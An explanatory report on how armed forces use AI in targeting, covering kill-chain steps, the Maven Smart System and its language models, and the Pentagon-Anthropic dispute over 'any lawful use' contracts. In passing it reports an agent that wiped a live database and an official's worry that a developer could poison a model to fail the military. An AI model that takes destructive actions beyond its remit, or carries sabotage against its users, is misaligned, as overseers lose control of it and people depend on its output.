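# AI models in military targeting, and the risks of delegating lethal or nuclear decisions to commercial models

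## What a kill chain is and what it means to delegate part of one

Military targeting means choosing what to attack, in what order and with what weapon, then checking the result. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence for part of this work. Pigman (2026), in *AI at war*, traces the American effort to 2017, when the Pentagon began using software to search drone footage that its analysts could not get through. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from a British defence institute, mentions similar work in China, Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. More recently, armed forces have added language models, which companies train mainly on text and which can answer questions, summarise documents, make plans and operate other programs. Governments, companies and critics disagree about how much of the work people should delegate to these models. They also disagree about delegation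 in nuclear command and control, meaning the people, sensors, communications and procedures by which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds nuclear use.

A "kill chain" is the military sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Despite the name, the Air Force applies the same steps to airdrops and information operations.

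### One target, six steps

Suppose a force is under rocket fire, and one of the launchers is on the back of an ordinary-looking lorry in an orchard near a village. This example follows the Air Force's steps for a kill chain.

The chain starts before anyone has seen the lorry. A commander decides which targets matter most, in this case rocket launchers, and staff point drones and satellites at the places where launchers are probably hidden. Software can then search hours of video and mark a long vehicle under the trees that was not there yesterday. The vehicle is still only a candidate, and the "find" step ends with its nomination for a closer look.

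To "fix" a target is to identify it and locate it precisely enough to hit. An officer may have to divert a second drone from another task to do this. Software can combine the drone's images with a radar return and an intercepted radio signal to compute coordinates. People make the identification, which the U.S. Air Force divides into levels: friend, foe or neutral, then the type of vehicle, then, where possible, its intent. A lorry full of irrigation pipe, seen from above at dusk, might well be mistaken for a launcher. The staff also estimate how long the target will stay within reach, which might be forty minutes.

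When the lorry drives off, the "track" step begins, and sensors must keep it in view continuously. If they lose it, staff must fix it again and perhaps find it again. Software can follow the lorry from one camera to the next, while a person decides which other tasks to take drones from. Analysts can also use recorded footage to trace the lorry back to a warehouse it left that morning, which then becomes a possible target too.

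The fourth step, confusingly named "target", can take the longest. Staff check the launcher against the no-strike list and the rules of engagement (the orders that state when a force may fire), estimate the harm to bystanders, choose a suitable weapon and seek approval. Software can compare the coordinates with the list, model the blast, work out which aircraft has the fuel and munitions, and offer two or three courses of action (proposed plans for, say, which unit strikes and how). A military lawyer advises, then a commander with the necessary authority approves the strike, refuses it or waits. From here on, "human approval" means the requirement that a person authorise each strike before it happens.

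In the "engage" step, someone confirms once more that the target is hostile, and the order goes to the weapon's operator, who must receive and understand it before firing. Software can transmit the order and steer the missile. In the "assess" step, software can compare pictures from before and after the strike and draft a report. Using that report, an analyst judges whether the launcher is out of action, and a commander decides whether to strike again.

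Real operations are less orderly. An armed drone that spots the lorry may complete "find" and "fix" almost at once, and may then go through the next steps without a lengthy approval process. The doctrine has also changed since the Air Force described the chain this way. The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) records a 1 May 2026 revision that added requirements for reducing and responding to civilian harm.

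### Planned targets and fleeting ones

The launcher and the warehouse will go through different targeting processes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) separates deliberate targeting, which deals with planned targets, from dynamic targeting, which deals with targets of opportunity. The distinction depends on time. Planners can schedule a strike on a vehicle, and a building may matter only once a certain person walks in, so the U.S. Air Force calls it a mistake to equate planned targets with buildings and fleeting ones with vehicles.

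Air planners have days to prepare a strike on the warehouse. They work towards an air tasking order, which normally assigns the missions for one 24-hour period, and begin detailed planning about 72 hours before it takes effect. Usually five orders are in progress at once, from one that is still only a set of objectives to one whose results analysts are studying. This schedule gives intelligence staff time to study what the warehouse does for the enemy, and planners time to compare weapons. After the commander has approved the missions, the authority to engage passes down to the crews who fly them.

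The steps for the launcher are the same in substance, but the staff have only minutes to complete them. They have less time to think about fuse settings or the direction of attack, and they may have to use whatever munition is already in the air. The Air Force lists harm to civilians and friendly troops among the risks of this haste, and tells commanders to weigh them against the risk of letting the target go.

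AI could change the pace of both. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that it offers a chance to revisit the decades-old 72-hour timeline with fewer staff and without loss of human judgment. Whether that judgment is preserved depends on how a force uses the time saved. If software produces a damage estimate in ten seconds instead of ten minutes, the commander can use the difference to take a second look at the lorry or to approve several more strikes.

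### What the law asks of the attacker

The law of armed conflict puts three duties on whoever plans or orders a strike, however little time there is. Distinction requires attackers to direct their attacks only at fighters and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires the attacker to take feasible steps to verify the target, to choose means and timing that reduce civilian harm, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

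In the launcher example, telling the launcher from a pipe lorry is a matter of distinction, the risk to the village is a matter of proportionality, and using the second drone is a precaution. Software can help with all three. It can, for example, estimate how many people are within the blast radius. But proportionality requires weighing that estimate against the military value of disabling the launcher, and no formula converts one into the other.

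CNN reports that the law holds commanders responsible for decisions to use lethal force but does not explicitly limit where in the kill chain AI may be used. A commander may therefore rely on software for any step, as long as the three duties are met, but is still responsible for the result.

### Two kinds of AI, and six degrees of delegation

The orchard example relies mainly on two technologies, computer vision and language models. Computer vision detects objects in images or video. It draws a box round the lorry and attaches a label, usually with a score for how confident the match is. Its errors are wrong labels. A language model works with documents and requests. An officer might ask it which vehicles have left the warehouse this week and which aircraft could reach the lorry in twenty minutes, and get back a written answer and a plan. Its errors are harder to see, because a false answer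 reads as smoothly as a true one. *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026), from the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, warns that this persuasiveness makes commanders and analysts more likely to accept what they read. Many language models now take in images as well, so one product may do both jobs. The Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-enabled targeting platform, combines the two technologies.

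"Delegating a decision to AI" can mean very different things, depending on which piece of work changes hands.

| What people delegate | What software does about the launcher | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting data | Drops the empty footage and keeps clips that show vehicles | Watches the clips and picks out suspects |
| Nominating a target | Marks the lorry as a probable launcher | Confirms or rejects the identification |
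| Ranking targets | Places the lorry above eleven other candidates | Chooses which to pursue |
| Recommending a weapon | Proposes an aircraft and a missile, with a damage estimate | Accepts, changes or refuses the plan |
| Approving | Authorises the strike under rules set beforehand | Writes the rules, and may be able to cancel |
| Releasing | Fires | Activates the system, and may supervise it |

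The rows are only roughly in order of seriousness. Leaving the moment of release to the weapon, after a commander has approved a strike on a particular lorry, is a smaller step than letting software approve strikes that a human pilot then carries out.

Delegating part of a kill chain can also mean letting AI start a step. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, relays a Bloomberg report on a new edition of the joint targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon approved in April 2026 but has not released. Under the earlier rules, a human operator starts each action, while the new edition envisages systems in which AI starts some steps and a person supervises. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously. Both can be true, because a system may open a file on the lorry, send a drone to look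 and draft the strike plan before it needs anyone's approval.

### How software shapes a decision it does not take

Say the cameras pass over 300 vehicles that afternoon. The software flags twelve, ranks the lorry first and attaches a plan for which it predicts no civilian casualties. The commander reads the top three entries and approves the first.

A person made that decision, but nobody looked at the other 288 vehicles, and the software may never have shown the option of watching the lorry for ten more minutes. If the casualty estimate rests on an old map that shows the farmhouse by the road as empty, then the commander judged proportionality from the software's estimate of zero civilian casualties. RUSI describes the general danger as technology driving human decisions when it should be enabling them, which is more likely when people and machines work at different speeds. Automation bias,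 the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, adds to this danger.

Human staffs have always shaped commanders' choices too, by filtering reports and leaving things out, and a tired analyst may miss a farmhouse that software would detect. So a choice is not wrong merely because a machine shaped it. But software can repeat an error on a larger scale, since one flaw in one program can recur in every strike plan of a campaign. Questioning an estimate is also less reliable when it comes from a language model. A commander can ask a captain which map an estimate came from, and a model will readily produce an answer to the same question, but that answer may not describe how the model actually arrived at the number.

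### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Most of the software described so far is decision support, which gives people assessments or options but does not itself release a weapon. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Pentagon's definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), also covers weapons that a person supervises and can override, provided they can select and engage targets without that person's input. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), there is no agreed international definition, and the American ones depend more on the operator's role than on technical sophistication, so a crude device can qualify while a very advanced planning tool may not.

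A semi-autonomous weapon falls between the two. It engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* finds the phrase about groups unclear. If an operator selects "the launchers in that convoy" and the missile's computer vision picks the vehicle, it is debatable whether the operator or the missile chose the target.

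The boundary between autonomous weapons and decision support is also unclear. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that software which picks targets and directs drones onto them should count as an autonomous weapon, because the lethal choice happens in the software, not in the drone. The argument is sound when no person reviews that choice before the drone acts on it. If a commander approves each strike, the same software remains decision support, provided the approval is a real check on the software's choice. The question has some urgency because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days.

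That directive has never made human approval compulsory. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the last revision, in 2023. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Brennan Center reads this to mean that broad human decisions about where and how to use a weapon may be enough. The Cove, an Australian Army site, compares this standard with Britain's, which is "appropriate human oversight". Neither standard by itself specifies whether someone must look at the lorry before the missile is fired.

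### What makes a commercial model different

A blast calculator does one job, which the military specifies, and testers can check its results against known explosions. A commercial model is a general-purpose AI model that a company develops for many customers and supplies to a military under contract. The same model may draft a hospital's letters and summarise intercepted communications. This breadth is attractive because one system can help at nearly every step of the kill chain, but it also makes testing very difficult because nobody can list in advance everything that officers will ask. RUSI adds that generative models may have a poor grasp of nuanced military policy.

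A commercial model also belongs to a company, which chooses the training data, decides when to replace one version with the next, and keeps much of the inner workings to itself. The Brennan Center argues that this limits the Pentagon's view of the software behind its most sensitive systems and makes it harder to look for biases that could lead to civilians being mistaken for military targets. Systems built for soldiers can be opaque too. In 2025 the US Army called a battlefield communications system from the defence contractors Palantir and Anduril a "black box".

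The sharper difference is that a commercial developer can restrict how its model is used, both by training it to refuse certain requests and by writing limits into the contract. If an air force asks such a model for a plan to strike the lorry, the model may refuse, or the contract may prohibit the request.

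## How AI models are used in targeting now

The best-documented case of a commercial language model in a kill chain involves the Maven Smart System, a platform that the data-analysis company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. Officers use its on-screen map to look for targets, choose a unit to strike them and send the order. Nearly all public information about Maven comes from the Pentagon, Palantir or people who spoke to journalists anonymously. The fullest account, CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, draws on all three, as well as on Katrina Manson's book about the programme and unpublished Palantir papers.

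### From data feed to strike order

Maven starts by collecting data. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, took in data from 179 sources, according to Manson. People in the industry told CSIS that the number has risen significantly since. The sources include drone video, several kinds of radar, intercepted signals and written documents. Many sensors store data in their own formats, so analysts used to consult them on separate systems and sometimes worked from printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the programme, recalls that people spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering the data and 3 per cent analysing it.

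Computer-vision models then search the imagery. When one finds a possible target in a live drone or satellite feed, a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen. There is too much imagery for people to sort by hand. Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images, and the Pentagon collects far more.

The label on a yellow box may be wrong, so analysts confirm or reject it. CSIS describes this check as quick and straightforward, and concludes that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour. But CSIS does not provide the figures needed to support that conclusion, such as how often the labels are wrong and how often a hurried analyst catches the error.

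The next step is choosing a weapon. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a detected target and sees which aircraft or other weapons are nearby, along with each one's distance, fuel and time to strike. An algorithm can propose and rank these options. For the lorry in the orchard, it might rank a jet twelve minutes away above a drone that is closer but nearly out of fuel.

The user can order the strike from the same screen and watch the result through the same sensors. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the system can also review damage reports after an attack and produce new target lists within minutes, but he does not name a source.

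Maven is a decision-support system because a person selects the target and orders the strike. The process is more complicated than the demonstrations make it look. According to Forecast International's *AI in Iran*, intelligence staff ordinarily build a database of thousands of possible targets, planners turn it into a war plan, and Maven compresses several stages of this work. Much of the software involved, including the programs that estimate blast and civilian harm, is older than any language model, and some of it is not AI. Forecast International therefore thinks it is a mistake to call Maven an "AI targeting system".

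### What the language model adds

Computer vision produces thousands of detections, and language models help people make sense of them. Sean Batir was Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, until 2025. He told Manson that language models can find patterns across time in thousands of detections, and that they can help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action.

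If computer vision had labelled long vehicles near a warehouse and an orchard on fifteen days, an officer could ask a language model which of them leave before dawn and where they go. Without the language model, an analyst would have to design that search.

Palantir's unpublished papers show which tools the company supplies. Maven Threads works on documents that users upload. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants with access to an organisation's own information and tools, and Maven Logic lets staff build functions on a language model without writing code. Another feature, which includes a searchable library of disclosure rules, helps officials decide which intelligence they may share with allies. This work is notoriously slow, and a language model may save more time on it than on tasks closer to the use of weapons. The papers are good evidence that the tools exist but weaker evidence of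 how officers use them in combat.

Palantir's demonstrations are even weaker evidence of current use. In a 2023 video, an analyst asks an AI assistant about battlefield conditions, receives proposed courses of action and starts carrying out parts of one from the same window. The scenario was invented and showed features that Palantir was still planning. In a March 2026 blog post, the company described an AI agent that took in detections from drone sensors and recommended next steps.

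The most striking claims come from anonymous sources. An official at the geospatial agency told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, in addition to a tenfold gain from computer vision. It is unclear whether the combined gain is fifteenfold or fiftyfold, and no published measurement supports either number. According to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, the *Washington Post* reported that Maven, with Anthropic's language model Claude embedded in it, suggested hundreds of targets in Iran, supplied precise coordinates and ranked them by importance.

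Sources disagree about how much of that work Claude did. According to Klare, commanders could use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. Forecast International, relying on Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, describes a smaller role in which Claude coordinates the other modules but does not detect objects or directly recommend targets. It acknowledges that its description of Maven's structure is somewhat speculative. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, the former Pentagon official Lauren Kahn describes Claude as sitting "on top" of existing software, like a chatbot, with no connection to weapons.

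These accounts differ less than they seem to. If an officer asks Claude for the missile batteries in a province, most important first, Claude assembles the list after other software has found the batteries and stored their coordinates. But Claude still influences which battery the officer reads about first. This is ranking, the third degree of delegation in the earlier table, even if nobody at the Pentagon would call it recommending a target. There is no public information on how often officers relied on Claude for such lists.

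### From drone footage to language models

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, but Maven had no language model until more than seven years later. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested against military work. Palantir took its place soon afterwards, and over the following years it added other kinds of data to the original drone footage and built the tools for choosing weapons and planning strikes.

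In November 2024 Palantir announced a partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to classified networks. CSIS calls Anthropic the first leading AI developer to work on them. In February 2026 Claude was still the only leading model on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), while OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were available only on unclassified ones. American forces reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela, through a Palantir system not named in the reports. They also used it, through Maven, in the war on Iran that began on 28 February.

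By then the Pentagon and Anthropic were in dispute over the terms of their contract, and President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. A Marine Corps colonel said on 20 March that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven, as Rozouvan and Barton report in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. But in the same week Stanley said that it would take more than a month even to start replacing the Anthropic products used in the Iran operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

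Sources differ on when the Pentagon stopped using Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September that about 90 per cent of classified work had moved to other models and that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. But *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026) reports that several people told the BBC Claude had remained in use until early October, including for operations against Iran. These accounts could both be true if the remaining classified work ran on systems other than Maven.

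The best evidence suggests that Maven now runs ChatGPT and Grok. Michael said that Maven users who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT liked it much better than Claude, and that they found Grok far faster than either. He was defending the switch when he said this, and he did not specify which tasks each model performs. Google has also agreed to supply its technology on classified networks, but that does not show that Gemini runs in Maven. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, told CBS in October that the change had not disrupted operations. *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) points out that this statement came from a contractor to the American military.

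Computing power may limit the choice of models as much as contracts do. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, said in September that the department cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon is therefore asking Congress to fund government-owned, contractor-run data centres.

### Scale and speed

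The most quoted measure of Maven's effect comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used the system in its Scarlet Dragon exercises in 2023 and 2024. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that the corps's targeting cell, with roughly 20 people, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. The software doesn't account for all of the hundredfold difference, because sensors and networks also improved a great deal in those twenty years, and staff on an exercise don't have to worry about hitting real civilian homes. CSET still thinks that similar tools could bring comparable gains to other staff work, such as resupplying artillery units with ammunition.

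According to CSIS, Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. CSIS says this was ten times what was possible before the system existed, but does not explain how it arrived at the older number. A White House count of 8 April put the total at more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. Klare lists over 2,000 command-and-control targets among them, along with 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 in Iran's industrial base, together a little under two-fifths of the total.

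Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is about 340 a day. If the first day accounted for 1,000, the other 37 averaged about 325, a third of the opening rate. That drop is easier to explain if most of the opening strikes came from plans that staff had prepared before the war than if software set the pace. The first day's total would then depend heavily on how many aircraft and missiles were ready. Maven may have helped to prepare those plans too. The targets that staff found after the fighting began would be a better test of its speed, but the published totals do not count them separately.

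The totals also don't isolate the language model's contribution. Stanley credited Maven as a whole with helping to strike the 13,000 targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, said "a variety of advanced AI tools" sift data in seconds so that leaders can decide faster than the enemy can react. The section on civilian harm addresses whether the faster pace led to more mistakes, such as the strike on a school in Minab on the first day.

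Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and Palantir claims that the number has doubled every six months for over two years. At that rate, Maven would have had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and 125,000 in September. Mazol's numbers are roughly consistent with this, at about 50,000 in January and over 100,000 by September.

Most of these people probably never choose a target. Every combatant command (one of the Pentagon's main regional or specialist headquarters) uses Maven, and *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the system is spreading into logistics, readiness and budgets. The Marine Corps widened its access on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). This spread makes Maven harder to replace, because a headquarters that uses it to plan both fuel deliveries and strikes cannot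 easily give up one use without the other.

The Pentagon has also committed to Maven for the longer term. In a memo of 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg directed that it become a "program of record", with its own place in the defence budget, by the end of September. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) quotes the memo's promise of stable funding and reports that the new status would also allow rigorous testing standards and clear lines of accountability. Feinberg signed the memo nine days into the Iran war, when commanders were already using Maven widely. For 2027 the Pentagon has requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network.

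### Agents that search on their own

The language models described so far answer officers' questions, but Agent Network, a tool the Pentagon announced on 25 June 2026, works without being asked. It uses AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf, often with a language model choosing the next step. *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, published by the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. Palantir supplies the foundation, and a smaller company, Lumbra, supplies software to coordinate the agents. The commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe are partners in the project.

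In the orchard example, an agent might connect a radar return with a vehicle in last night's footage, check which aircraft were free and present the commander with three options, without anyone having to ask about the warehouse. The department says Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", so it counts as decision support. But it also fits the new joint doctrine's reported idea of AI starting some steps itself. According to MeriTalk, department officials also expect the agents to support "predictive targeting", which presumably means estimating where a target will be or what it will do next.

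The announcement promises rigorous testing but reports no results, and it mentions no strike in which commanders have used the tool. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* reports several doubts, including one from Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP. He argued in 2025 that a language model can perform only a limited number of operations for each token, the small unit of text it works in. If a task requires more, he argued, the model cannot carry it out reliably and will produce a made-up answer. The limit is real, but it applies to what the model computes by itself. An agent can pass a fuel calculation to an ordinary program and use the result, so its reliability depends largely on which parts of the job the designers leave to the model.

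Supervising agents is a more practical concern. Illia Pashkov, the founder of SINT Labs, told Defense One that agents can compress weeks of analysts' work into an afternoon, but also described a company whose agent had wiped a live database. Pashkov worries about a confident agent with no log of its actions and no person responsible for it. A Pentagon intelligence security official who does not work on Agent Network admitted that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge when many offices are building their own.

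The Army is also studying how to tell such agents what a commander wants. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes COA-GPT, a research testbed in which leaders direct planning agents by drawing on a shared map. Researchers can swap its components and test it with soldiers. This is useful because an agent that misreads an arrow on the map could produce a polished plan for the wrong location.

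### Other armed forces

Israel's best-known systems, Lavender and the Gospel, differ from Maven in what they identify. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that Lavender used surveillance data to score people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. His sources, six Israeli intelligence officers, said it had at one point marked as many as 37,000 people. The Gospel marks buildings. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence, but it has publicly described the Gospel as a way to produce targets quickly.

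Neither Maven nor Lavender appears to be a language model. A yellow box in Maven usually marks an object that an analyst can look at, such as a launcher, whereas Lavender's score was an inference about a person based on their communications and contacts, which is harder to check. The Israeli military does use commercial models at an earlier stage. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology had risen steeply after October 2023. It also reported that the military used Microsoft's cloud to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, which staff could then compare with the military's own targeting systems. A mistranslation could therefore affect the choice of a target even though no commercial model made that choice.

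NATO's communications agency completed its purchase of Maven from Palantir on 25 March 2025, for use in the command that runs the alliance's operations, according to the encyclopaedia article *Project Maven*. Britain announced a partnership with Palantir that September, covering AI for military decisions and targeting, with opportunities worth up to £750 million over five years. Neither deal shows which language models the buyers use, or whether they have used one to plan a strike.

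Ukraine has far more combat experience with such software than NATO. Its forces share a digital battlefield map called Delta, which combines drone video, satellite images and reports from people on the ground. Some of their drones use computer vision to stay on a target after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said in 2023 that the company was responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine, but this is a supplier's estimate of its own role. There is much less evidence that Ukraine uses language models in strike decisions.

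The public evidence on China is mostly about research. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers with links to the People's Liberation Army had adapted Llama, a model from the American company Meta that anyone can download, into a military question-and-answer tool called ChatBIT. The researchers suggested that it might later help with planning and command decisions. This shows that an armed force can build on a commercial model without a contract with the company that made it, but it is far from proof that Chinese officers use language models to choose targets.

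## The case for any lawful military use

Supporters of this position, most bluntly Pentagon leaders, argue that an armed force that buys a commercial model should be free to use it for anything the law allows. They say the supplier may advise the military and build in safeguards it wants, but should have no power to forbid a lawful use.

### The contract term

The phrase "any lawful use" comes from the AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed and the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. Most of it is about speed and making the military an "AI-first" force, but Hegseth also orders the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". A usage policy lists what a company's customers may not do with its product. Hegseth gave the Pentagon's acquisition chief 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use"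 language into every contract for AI services.

An "any lawful use" term removes the contract's own limits on military use but leaves other rules in place. If a contract bans help with strikes, an officer may not ask the model which aircraft could hit the lorry in the orchard. Under "any lawful use" the officer may ask, but must still identify the launcher, consider the risk to the village and get a commander's approval. The model may also still refuse because its developer trained it to, so the Pentagon wants a say in that training too. Emil Michael, its research chief, said in remarks reported by DefenseScoop that the military needs guardrails, but "tuned for our use cases — so long as they're lawful".

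President Trump went further in June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that soldiers depend on, or change it significantly without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they may grant waivers of up to a year. The memorandum does not use the phrase "any lawful use", but the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads it as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

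Outside groups disagreed about the memorandum. Rocco welcomed it on behalf of an AI policy group in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*. EPIC, a privacy organisation, dismissed the memorandum's promises on constitutional rights as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

### Elected governments should decide how force is used

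Elected officials, rather than software suppliers, should set limits on the use of force, because voters can remove a president or a senator who misuses it. A supplier that can forbid a lawful strike shares in the decision without being accountable to voters for it.

Michael made this argument in February 2026, during the dispute with Anthropic. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026), he said that no company would "dictate a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed". In 2019, after Google left Project Maven, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, similarly argued in the *Washington Post* that technology executives should not make policy.

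The argument is also practical. Michael told Pirate Wires that Anthropic wanted to judge any case outside its terms of service itself, and might allow exceptions. He replied that he could not foresee every exception a department of three million people would need. A targeting team with forty minutes before a launcher moves has no time to ask a company for one. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Michael also worried that a rogue developer could "poison the model" so that it fails the military. No contract term would prevent such sabotage, and the Pentagon would have to detect it by testing the model.

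The main problem with the argument is that a use may be lawful only because legislators have never considered it. In a CBS interview quoted by Fortune (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the example of domestic mass surveillance. He said some of it "actually isn't illegal", because it was never useful before AI. Neither voters nor their representatives have chosen to allow such uses.

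Defenders can reply that Congress should fill such gaps. Amodei largely agrees, acknowledging that a private company can't keep deciding these questions in the long term. Congress has begun to act. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The bill urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI, but it would also require that operators be able to supervise and stop these systems, and that the systems record how they selected targets. It would bar AI from any part in a decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Much of the text came from two Democrats, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

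However, a committee draft is not binding, and the technology may outpace any law Congress passes. Republican Senator Mike Rounds said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that a new policy on military AI can be out of date within six months.

The argument from democratic authority is stronger as a defence of Congress than of the Pentagon, because an appointed secretary, not Congress, wrote the "any lawful use" term. A company's refusal to sell works as a veto only when the government cannot buy a similar model elsewhere. The Pentagon was close to that position in early 2026, when Claude was the only leading model on its classified systems.

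### Law and command responsibility already cover every strike

The law of armed conflict applies to every attack, whatever tools the attacker uses, and a commander is responsible for the result. The Pentagon adds its own rules on testing and human judgment. So a supplier's ban is either unnecessary, because it repeats a rule that already binds the military, or illegitimate, because it forbids something that the proper authorities have decided to allow.

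A Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". In a January speech reported by Air University, Hegseth similarly redefined "responsible AI" as truthful AI that the department uses securely and "within the laws governing the activities of the department".

The most important of the Pentagon's own rules is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The latest public version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. It requires weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that Just Security points out has no agreed definition. In 2016, American diplomats described the phrase as deliberately vague, because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances. An operator has seconds to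 supervise a gun that shoots down rockets, but perhaps an hour to supervise a drone searching a valley.

The rest of the directive is more specific. The military must test each weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy trying to defeat it. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request input from the operator. Its controls must make clear what it is doing and how to switch it off, and lawyers must review the weapon.

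Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The research chief joins them for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. The deputy secretary may waive this review for urgent military need.

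Several kinds of system are exempt from the review, and some fall outside the directive altogether, as versions of the orchard example show.

| System | Does the directive apply? | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| A missile that homes in on the one lorry an officer selected | Yes, as a semi-autonomous weapon | No |
| A supervised gun that shoots down rockets aimed at a staffed base | Yes, as an autonomous weapon | No, because it defends a base against objects |
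| A drone that searches the valley and attacks any launcher it finds | Yes, as an autonomous weapon | Yes, unless the deputy secretary waives it |
| Software that ranks the lorry first and drafts the strike plan | Apparently not, because it is not itself a weapon | No |

The drone in the third row counts as autonomous because its operator has chosen only a type of target. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a specific group that an operator has selected, but under the directive's glossary a type of tank or aircraft doesn't count as such a group. Just Security describes a case in which a swarm of drones sets out to attack a tank formation, but the formation scatters before they arrive. The definition doesn't settle whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one.

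The directive also excludes cyber weapons and mines. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that it does not bind the CIA, which has played an active part in armed drone operations. Experts consulted by Breaking Defense (2023) thought the 2023 revision made the review procedure much clearer without adding major new limits.

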